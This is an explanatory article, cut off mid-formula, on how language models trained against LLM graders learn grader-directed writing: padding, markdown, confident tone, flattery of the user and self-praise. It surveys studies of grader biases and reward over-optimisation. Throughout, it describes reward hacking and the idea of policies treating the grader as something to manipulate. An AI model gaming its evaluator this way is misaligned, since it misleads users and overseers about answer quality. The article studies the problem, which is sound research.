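# How language models learn to write for an LLM grader: length, formatting and phrasing shaped by the evaluator's preferences

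## How a language model is trained against an LLM grader

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text. Developers then train them to answer questions usefully, in a stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a growing share of tasks, the score comes from another language model, which reads the answer and returns a number or a verdict.

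An LLM grader is a large language model that scores the answers of another model, called the policy, while the policy is being trained. Papers also call the grader a judge or verifier. Its output, the training score, is an imperfect measure of answer quality, because graders also tend to give higher scores to text that is longer, tidier or more confident when the content is no better. A policy can learn these features from its training. Grader-directed writing is length, wording or layout that a policy adopts because the grader rewards it and not because the task needs it. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the training score in ways that do not serve the task.

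### Why the grader is a language model

A short program can score some tasks, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Most writing cannot be checked this way. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from a Google DeepMind team, call tasks that lack such a check "fuzzy" and include writing quality and open-ended research among them. Coding is also partly fuzzy, because tests can show that a program works but not that anyone will be able to maintain it. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a fine-tuning feature that the company is phasing out, recommends using a language model as the grader "when code falls short".

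People graded models' answers before language models did. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model (a language model altered to output a single number) learns to predict their choices, and the model being trained learns from those predictions. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs 1 to 10 dollars or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Human raters also can't keep up with long tasks, where, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out, a single attempt can now run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

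Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb from the early debates about replacing human raters, that human judgements are noisier but less biased than model judgements. This is folk wisdom, not a measurement, but the distinction matters because random errors largely cancel over thousands of gradings, while a bias points the same way each time and accumulates during training.

### One training step

Many recent studies of LLM graders use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. One step goes like this:

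1. The training program draws a prompt from a large collection.
2. The policy writes several answers to it. They differ because a language model picks each token partly at random.
3. The grader reads the answers and returns a score for each.
4. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below.
5. The algorithm changes the policy's weights so that the tokens of answers with positive advantage become more probable and those of answers with negative advantage less so.

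The advantage of answer $i$ in a group with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), relied on a separate network to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average for this, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. The update also contains a clipping rule that limits how far one step can move the policy and, optionally, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

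In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, regardless of which part earned the score. If an answer scores well for a correct explanation but also contains three paragraphs of padding, the update makes both the explanation and the padding more probable.

A full run repeats this step many times, over batches of prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight answers per prompt and trained for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. When the grader reasoned at length before scoring, it ran on as many machines as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, but scored them with a learned reward model. An LLM grader can replace that reward model without changing the formula. *MatrixReward* (2026) still uses this arrangement as a baseline for newer methods, with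 one overall score per answer, normalised within the group.

### Three forms of grading

In the simplest form of training, the grader scores each answer separately. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), for example, the grader sees the prompt, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and gives a mark from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. Whole-number marks are coarse, so many answers in a group will tie. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the grader assigned to it. If the grader puts 60 per cent probability on a 7 and 40 per cent on an 8, the score is 7.4.

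The grader can instead choose the better of two answers. Liu and colleagues turned these choices into scores by comparing every pair of answers in the group and using each answer's share of wins, so an answer that beats five of the seven others scores 5/7. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and training took roughly six times as long as when the grader scored each answer separately. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) extends the idea by showing the grader several answers together and asking it to select a fixed number of winners.

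A grader with a rubric marks each criterion in a written list as met or not met. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, mostly in medicine and science. They gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, the total is 3.0, and an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.3/3.0, or about 0.77. Some rubrics also list faults, as in the health questions used by *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where an answer loses points for each negatively weighted criterion it meets.

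Rubric verdicts give more information than a choice between two answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two sets of rubric verdicts can be used to work out which answer wins, whereas a bare preference does not reveal which criteria either answer met. Training with rubrics can also produce a better policy. Gunjal and colleagues compared their rubrics with a grader that judges overall quality without a list of criteria, and report relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure calls for caution, because HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics and the same model served as grader in training and evaluation. The gain on the science test is more convincing because multiple-choice questions have right answers. Rubrics can still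 be over-optimised if a policy can satisfy their criteria without writing a better answer.

By the time the advantage formula applies, all of these forms have come down to one number per answer.

### What a biased score does to the update

Suppose the policy writes four answers, A to D, to one prompt, with true quality 7, 6, 6 and 5. B and D are long and neatly laid out, and the grader adds 1.5 to each of their scores for that reason alone.

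| Answer | True quality | Grader's score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good, short | 7 | 7 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| B: average, padded | 6 | 7.5 | 0 | 1.34 |
| C: average, short | 6 | 6 | 0 | −1.34 |
| D: poor, padded | 5 | 6.5 | −1.41 | −0.45 |

If the update used true scores, it would reinforce A, suppress D and leave the two average answers, B and C, alone. With the grader's scores, it most strongly reinforces B, which is padded, and most strongly suppresses C, which is exactly as good as B. D, the worst answer, ranks above C.

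Subtracting the mean removes whatever the four answers' scores have in common. If all four answers had been long and received the extra 1.5, the advantages would have gone back to 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A bias towards length therefore acts only through differences within a group. But sampling keeps producing such differences, and if the bias still favours the longer answers in a group after answers have become longer on average, training will keep pushing length up.

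Dividing by the standard deviation means that when the answers to a prompt hardly differ in quality, even a slight bias in the grader can determine the direction of the whole update for that prompt. Suppose all four answers deserve a 6 and the grader adds 0.1 to the two padded ones. The scores are 6, 6.1, 6 and 6.1, and the advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. A bonus of 1.5 would have produced the same advantages.

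Still, A gets a positive advantage in the example. Training on a biased grader teaches the model to write somewhat better as well as to pad, which helps explain why such runs often begin well.

### Over-optimisation

The classic measurement of what happens next comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which predates the widespread use of LLM graders. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied learned reward models at OpenAI. Asking people to rate the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then trained the policy on the scores of a small model only. In the terms used here, the gold model was a reference grader, a stronger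 or independent grader that checks the policy but never rewards it.

The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that for reinforcement learning the gold score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains by moving away from the start, and $\beta$ how quickly further movement reduces that gain. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so a smaller $\beta$ means a later peak. Gao and colleagues could keep $\alpha$ the same for reward models of every size and vary only $\beta$, and the larger reward models peaked later. Penalising the policy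 for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of preference labels.

True quality can fall rather than just level off. For example, this can happen when scoring errors are concentrated in particular kinds of answer. A fixed bonus for padding is such an error, because the policy can always add more padding. Random error alone is not enough to cause a decline. Gao and colleagues work through a case in which the training score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for high noise, so true quality rises by less than the score, but it still rises.

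Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert explains that an over-optimised policy scores well on new prompts too; the fault lies in what the score measures. Holding back test prompts is therefore no protection if the same grader marks the responses.

The pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. The pattern has since appeared with LLM graders. Liu and colleagues trained policies on graders that score without reasoning first. On held-out prompts, these policies mostly reached the maximum score of 9 from their own grader, while their scores from a stronger reference grader fell. In the paper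 behind the Google DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics problems, where they could measure accuracy against the true answers without using those answers for reward. Accuracy peaked at about 73 per cent, then fell as the grader's scores kept rising. Training on the true answers instead reached about 77 per cent.

That experiment could locate the peak only because the answers were known. Kenton and colleagues observe that the fuzzy tasks for which developers need LLM graders have no known answers to check against, so developers cannot tell from the score when to stop training.

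### Habit, and reasoning about the grader

This process requires no intention on the policy's part, and the policy does not need access to the grader's instructions, its own scores, or any information that a grader exists. In the loop above, random sampling made answer B long, the grader gave it a high score, and the update made similar answers more probable. After a few hundred such steps, the policy has learned a habit of writing long answers to everything.

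A capable model may also represent that its output will be graded, either in reasoning it writes before answering or only in its internal activity. This is grader awareness. If the model's behaviour then depends on its representation of what the grader rewards, the behaviour is reward-seeking, which takes a separate kind of experiment to establish. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction, placing policies that amplify surface features such as length at one level and policies that treat the evaluator as an object to manipulate at another. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that training on simple shortcuts can lead from the first level to the second, but this is part of a hypothesis they propose to unify many separate results. A model can also learn to amplify surface features without reasoning about the grader.

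A policy may pad its answers out of habit or because it expects a reward for padding. On any single answer, the two kinds of policy may produce the same text and so get the same training score. They should behave differently if told that the next grader deducts marks for length. The policy that expects a reward should stop padding, while the habitual one should continue unless it follows the implied instruction to be brief.

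## What LLM graders reward besides quality

A preference that has nothing to do with quality is easiest to measure on fixed texts, before any policy trains against the grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that a grader gives an answer $y$ as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

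where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is whatever the grader adds or subtracts for other features, and $\epsilon$ is random error. In ordinary answers the first two terms vary together. A long answer may score well because it covers more or because the grader favours length, and the score alone does not separate the two. Experimenters therefore compare two versions of one answer that differ in a single surface feature. If the versions really are equally good, the quality terms cancel and any consistent difference in score comes from $B$. Graders can also favour an answer for its place in the prompt, so careful studies show each pair in both orders or randomise the order.

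### Length

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named verbosity bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 model answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3 per cent), while GPT-4 did so in only two. All three graders declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the padding made the difference. A grader that resists crude repetition may still favour length in subtler cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments as the word limit rose from 100 to 300, even when they were worse.

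Later measurements disagree, and much depends on which grader is tested and how. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long, which a model had written to add elaboration but no new facts. Five graders chose the better version in each pair or declared a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter, so it ranges from −1 to +1. A parallel test compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup for headings, bullets and bold type.

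| Grader | Preference for the longer version | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

These graders all date from 2024 or 2025. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It used 500 questions in mathematics and science, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other, and padded each answer in turn with redundant phrases. Both versions are needed because a grader that rewards padding makes errors only when the worse answer is padded, while one that penalizes padding does so only when the better answer is padded.

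Padding an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose it more often, by 13 percentage points when it was the worse answer and by 9 when it was the better one. The 2026 graders hardly reacted to padding on the worse answer, but they chose the better answer 10 to 19 points less often when it was padded. The prompt told all the graders to ignore length, which may help explain why the 2026 graders look different from some of Soumik's, which had a minimal prompt. But GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding despite the same instruction. The newer graders may not be making a mistake, since the clearer answer may no longer be the clearer of the two once it is padded.

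Reward models have also shifted towards favouring concise answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution to a mathematics problem 83.7 per cent of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5 per cent when it was concise. Four newer reward models were all more accurate when the correct solution was concise.

The largest survey also reports a decline, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 graders on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 for every grader. They warn against generalising from one prompt and one measure. The answers also differed in content, so the result does not show how the same graders would treat padding.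 The near-zero correlation is puzzling because, on the same question set, *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found that length correlated strongly with win rate for both human annotators and GPT-4. A grader that agreed with those annotators should show some of that correlation, unless it appears only in models' overall win rates and not in single verdicts.

Graders that handle images or audio still show the older preference for length. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave graders that handle both images and text a choice between an answer and a wordier equivalent, and found them more vulnerable to verbosity than to the order of the answers. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested graders on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and every grader preferred the longer one.

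Verbosity bias has therefore shrunk or reversed in the newest text graders, at least when they choose between two answers. Many training runs instead have the grader score one answer at a time, which Lukassen and colleagues did not test.

### Layout

Soumik's markdown scores are larger than the length scores for four of the five graders. The two preferences are separate, because Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer but strongly preferred the formatted one. Soumik averaged the markdown scores over both answer orders, so position does not explain them.

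Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a similar preference with a more elaborate control. A language model that rewrites an answer as a list may also improve its wording. They therefore had a model add a feature, such as list formatting or extra length, and then remove it in a second rewrite, and they compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. The models under test preferred the list-like version 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent.

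Layout matters much less when one answer is plainly wrong. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, added step headers, typeset equations and labels to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and left the correct solutions as plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution 97.6 per cent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2 per cent and Gemma 4 91.2 per cent. Layout can decide between equally good answers, but it rarely leads a judge to choose a wrong answer over a correct one. It can still affect training, where several answers from one policy to the same prompt may differ only slightly in quality.

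### Tone, citations and reasoning

Yin and colleagues built two more tests from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In one, the wrong answer used assertive phrases such as "It is definitively established that", while the correct answer hedged. In the other, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, while the correct answer cited none.

| Grader | Correct choices, wrong answer confident | Correct choices, wrong answer with fake citations |
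|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% |

Yin and colleagues do not report how often the graders were right without these additions, so the table does not isolate the effect of either one. But the questions come from the same source, so their difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the columns. Adding a warning about authority bias to the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the citation test from 78.8 to 90.6 per cent. Part of that gain may have been easy to achieve, because the answer with citations was always wrong and any added suspicion would have helped.

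Lukassen and colleagues found that citations had the opposite effect on the 2026 graders. When they appended an invented book, web address or quotation to one of two answers, these graders chose that answer less often, by 14 to 36 points when it was the worse answer and by 32 to 39 when it was the better one. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it more often. Some of the citations were absurd, such as a remark about a bird leaving its nest credited to Nelson Mandela. Yin and colleagues worked their fake evidence into the argument, where it presumably looked more relevant. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could show whether this penalty is a fault.

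The largest effect in the study came from emotional tone. The better answer lost 55 to 77 points with the 2026 graders when rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful voice. The original two answers differed mainly in clarity, and an angry rewrite may well be less clear, so some of the drop could reflect sound judgement.

A show of reasoning fools LLM graders less often than it used to. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense but kept its final result, which made the other answer the better one. GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the change in 35 of 100 cases beyond chance, and the 2026 graders overlooked it in 2 to 10. However, such nonsense is easier to spot than reasoning that is wrong but plausible.

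Bharadwaj and colleagues add two features that are less obvious to a reader, jargon and vagueness. A vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few concrete ones. For each feature, the reward models' preferences contradicted those of the majority of human raters in more than half of the pairs.

### Praise for the user and for the answer itself

LLM graders preferred answers that agreed effusively with the user's opinion over neutral versions in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. People preferred the effusive answers about half the time. This is one of the widest gaps between graders and people in the study.

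Answers can also include self-praise, such as a claim to be complete and meet every requirement. Wang, Hao and colleagues list this among the known preferences of graders, but the reports they cite come largely from training runs. In their own experiment, they chose the size of the bonus that self-praise added to the score, so they did not measure how much graders favor it. A simple test on fixed text would be to add one sentence of self-praise to a copy of an answer and see how the score changes.

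### Text that resembles the grader's own

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 per cent higher than human judges did, and that Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 per cent higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the graders also favoured some other models. The researchers left open whether the graders were biased towards their own answers, because they could not easily rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality.

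Later studies leave the answers unchanged and use reference graders to check the model's choices. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) had models compare their own summaries of news articles with another model's, showing each pair in both orders. A model's preference for its own summary counted as legitimate if the reference graders agreed, and as self-preference bias if they chose the other summary. The bias persisted when the model knew which summary was its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also used reference graders and found that the answer's style and the grader's post-training data both affect the size of the bias.

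Reference graders do not remove every confound. A model that gets a hard question wrong will often rate its own wrong answer highly, but it might rate another model's wrong answer just as highly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore used models of matched capability as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for themselves. Self-preference is real, but earlier studies without this baseline probably overstated it.

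A grader can favour its own work without recognising it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites evidence that graders give higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, meaning text that is more predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) is one source of this explanation. A model's own text is predictable to it almost by definition, and so, to some extent, is text from closely related models. If this is right, a policy from the same family as its grader would start with a small advantage unrelated to the quality of its writing.

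### Telling a bias from a correct preference

Some of these preferences may be reasonable. A longer answer can be more complete, and headings can help a reader find things. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis which concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. That conclusion is a strong objection to any study that only correlates length with verdicts.

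Soumik also tests pairs in which the longer answer is better. In 25 cases the grader compared a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40 per cent of its length. All five graders chose the complete version in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. A grader that only counted words would prefer the longer text both here and in the expansion test, which added filler, while one that ignored both length and completeness would choose at random between the full answer and the cut one. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to the ideal, choosing the complete answer 96 per cent of the time and leaning slightly against filler. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the complete answer every time but still rewarded filler, so a grader can correctly prefer complete answers and still be biased towards length.

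It is harder to tell whether a preference for layout is a bias, because no fact makes a bulleted answer right or wrong. Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the markdown pairs. They preferred markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while every grader except GPT-4o preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. That looks like a bias, but two annotators are very few. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and found that people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. The two studies used different rewrites, and people may like some kinds of layout more than others. Graders appear to favour markdown strongly, but it is less certain how much more they favour it than a typical reader does.

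Human choices are an imperfect standard, since people can be swayed by appearance too. Where a question has a known answer, researchers can count errors instead. They also need to know how often the grader's verdict changes when the prompt stays the same. Lukassen and colleagues sent every original pair twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when they added a feature. Without that correction, random changes can look like bias. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, reversed about 9 per cent of its verdicts on general questions when given the same prompt again.

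### Where the preferences come from

LLM graders may have learned these preferences from human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples of the preference data behind several widely used reward models. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. The length correlation that *InspectorRAGet* found in human verdicts also supports this explanation.

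Reward models favour some features more than people do, and inheriting human preferences does not explain the difference. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, a feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices on the same pairs. The limits of the training data explain part of this gap. Raters may have picked a structured answer because it was also better organised or more thorough, but the data record only the choice, so a model trained to predict the choices can learn to rely on the structure itself.

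Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether training data cause the problem by training the reward models further on added examples in which an answer with the unwanted feature loses to one without it. The average gap between the models' and people's rates of preferring the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and it rose slightly for structure and flattery, where the correction overshot. This is good evidence that training data cause part of the problem in reward models. Extending that conclusion to commercial LLM graders is an extrapolation, because their developers do not publish the training data.

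The remaining explanation is that a grader without a correct answer to compare against may judge an answer by how it looks. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten math problems, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings with the standard prompt, in 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and in 3 when it had a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked directly, so the answers it was grading had misled it. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) found in *Graders Should Cheat* that reference solutions and problem-specific guidelines improve grading on much harder problems too. These results show that a reference helps, but not that graders without one judge by appearance.

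More direct support comes from Lukassen and colleagues' tests of eight typed decision models, which are graders that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In most of these tests, an irrelevant feature reversed 30 per cent of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and a citation on the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts. *AudioJudge* similarly found that verbosity bias mattered mainly when two answers were close in quality.

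The same probabilities suggest that counting only reversed verdicts understates how much these features would affect a policy's training. In the tests of order, tone, claimed majority opinion and citations on the worse answer, a typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19 to 24 per cent of prompts. If a training program computes the score from such probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did when they averaged the possible marks, the feature changes the reward even when the verdict stays the same.

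## Why answers grow longer in training, and how scores are corrected for length

Even when a grader's preference for length is too weak to change any verdict, it can make a policy's answers several times longer, because training applies the preference again at every update.

### How a small preference compounds

A simplified model gives a sense of the arithmetic. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of an answer by $1 + \eta A$, where $A$ is the answer's advantage and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the update. Advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the policy's average answer length $\mu$ changes by

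$$\Delta\mu = \eta \, \rho \, s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of length among answers to the same prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their lengths and their scores. Policies that write longer answers usually vary more in length too. If $s$ stays at 30 per cent of the average, a correlation of 0.1 and an $\eta$ of 0.1 lengthen the answers by 0.3 per cent per update. Nobody would notice that from one step to the next, but after 400 updates the answers are 3.3 times as long. A correlation of 0.1 means that length accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance in scores.

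In real runs, the correlation between length and score may start high because the policy's first answers leave things out, then fall once its answers are complete. A maximum length, or a penalty for moving away from the starting model, slows the growth. If the correlation is negative, answers shrink. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses grew without limit when its rubric-based reward had no length penalty. Under plain GRPO, with a reward for the outcome only, responses shrank almost to nothing because the policy could earn the reward without reasoning first.

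### Early measurements

Before LLM graders were common in training, Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) how much of the reward gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO against reward models learned from three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between replies in a conversation (RLCD). They grouped answers from before and after training by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards within each bin. A gain within a bin has almost nothing to do with length, and the rest of the total gain comes from answers moving into longer bins.

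| Preference data | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks, because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. The share was 15.1 per cent in a run that had more overlap because it used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. The Stack figure may look better than it should, because the starting answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

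For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred the resulting policies to the starting model about as often as they preferred the normally trained ones. Another test suggests that the annotators were not simply choosing longer answers. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 per cent, while training on the length reward gave 118 tokens and 56 per cent. Training for length had evidently changed what the answers contained. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add description to reach the target length.

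They also traced the reward model's strong preference for length to a slight one in the data. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7 per cent of the comparisons. Yet even before policy training began, the reward model's scores for eight answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72. Most of the comparisons were hard to learn from, and those the reward model learned to predict with confidence were largely ones in which the longer answer had won.

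In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters grade its own answers from 0 to 5. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring of four answers with the lowest. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the winner of a pair more probable relative to the loser, and then had the new model write and grade the next batch. Its answers on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, averaged 1,092 characters before any self-graded training, 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. They grew longer even though the grading prompt reserved the fifth point for answers "without extraneous information". The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent.

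Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the rise. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and the later models again did better. That suggests some real improvement, though people can be swayed by length too. Lambert counts these results among the leaderboard scores that did not hold up in real use. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding, which trains the model's grading as well as its answers, added an explicit measure to counter length bias.

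### Cases from 2026

Wang, Tian and colleagues call the exploitation of writing style, particularly length, the most common form of reward hacking. *How2Everything* (2026) tests for this directly by training models with and without a correction for length. The models wrote step-by-step instructions for tasks such as making a terracotta pot. An 8-billion-parameter grader compared these with reference instructions and checked for any failure serious enough to stop a reader from reaching the goal. The correction was a separate reward that kept the text close to the length of the reference.

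With the length reward, Qwen3 4B's score rose from 30.3 to 43.5 and Qwen3 8B's from 38.5 to 48.6, while their texts stayed about as long as the references. Without it, the texts grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times the length of the references, and scores rose a lot, which *How2Everything* considers consistent with length gaming. Some of that improvement may be genuine, because the grader counts a missing temperature or a vague step as a failure, and a longer step has more room for such details. The gains with the length reward are easier to trust because they remained when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same texts.

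Longer answers can also score higher when the grader has no preference for length. Many rubric criteria check whether an answer mentions something, and an answer that covers more will meet more of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench. Across 4,000 pairs of a prompt and a training stage, length correlated strongly with meeting these criteria and hardly at all with meeting criteria that require something to be absent. These correlations cannot establish whether the criteria caused the growth.

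A few extra words can also lower a model's score. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental branch of a model for English and eight Indian languages, trained against an LLM grader that compares answers for helpfulness. The branch gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but lost 24 to 38 points on extractive question answering, where the task is to copy a short phrase out of a passage. The model had given the bare phrase before this training, but afterwards it put the phrase in a sentence, which added 9 to 17 tokens at the median. The right phrase still appeared about as often as before.

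The loss comes from F1, which balances recall (how much of the reference answer the response contains) against precision (how much of the response belongs to the reference answer). Suppose a response contains all three words of the reference and twelve others. Recall is 1, precision is 0.2, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.33. A person chatting with the model might well prefer the longer response, so the grader's preference may be sound for conversation. Raj and colleagues conclude that the model's habit of elaborating in conversation had spread to a task that calls for short answers. They evaluated the policy after only 20 steps of this training.

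The policy also reasoned before answering, in text that the grader never saw. GRPO still reinforces this reasoning because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. The length of the reasoning drifted, and attempts to control it went badly at first, as described below.

### Correcting an evaluation score

An evaluation can correct scores for length after grading, without changing the grader. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer to each instruction with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that asking the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate from 50 to 22.9 per cent, while asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3 per cent.

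Their correction starts by fitting a logistic regression to the grader's recorded preferences. The probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

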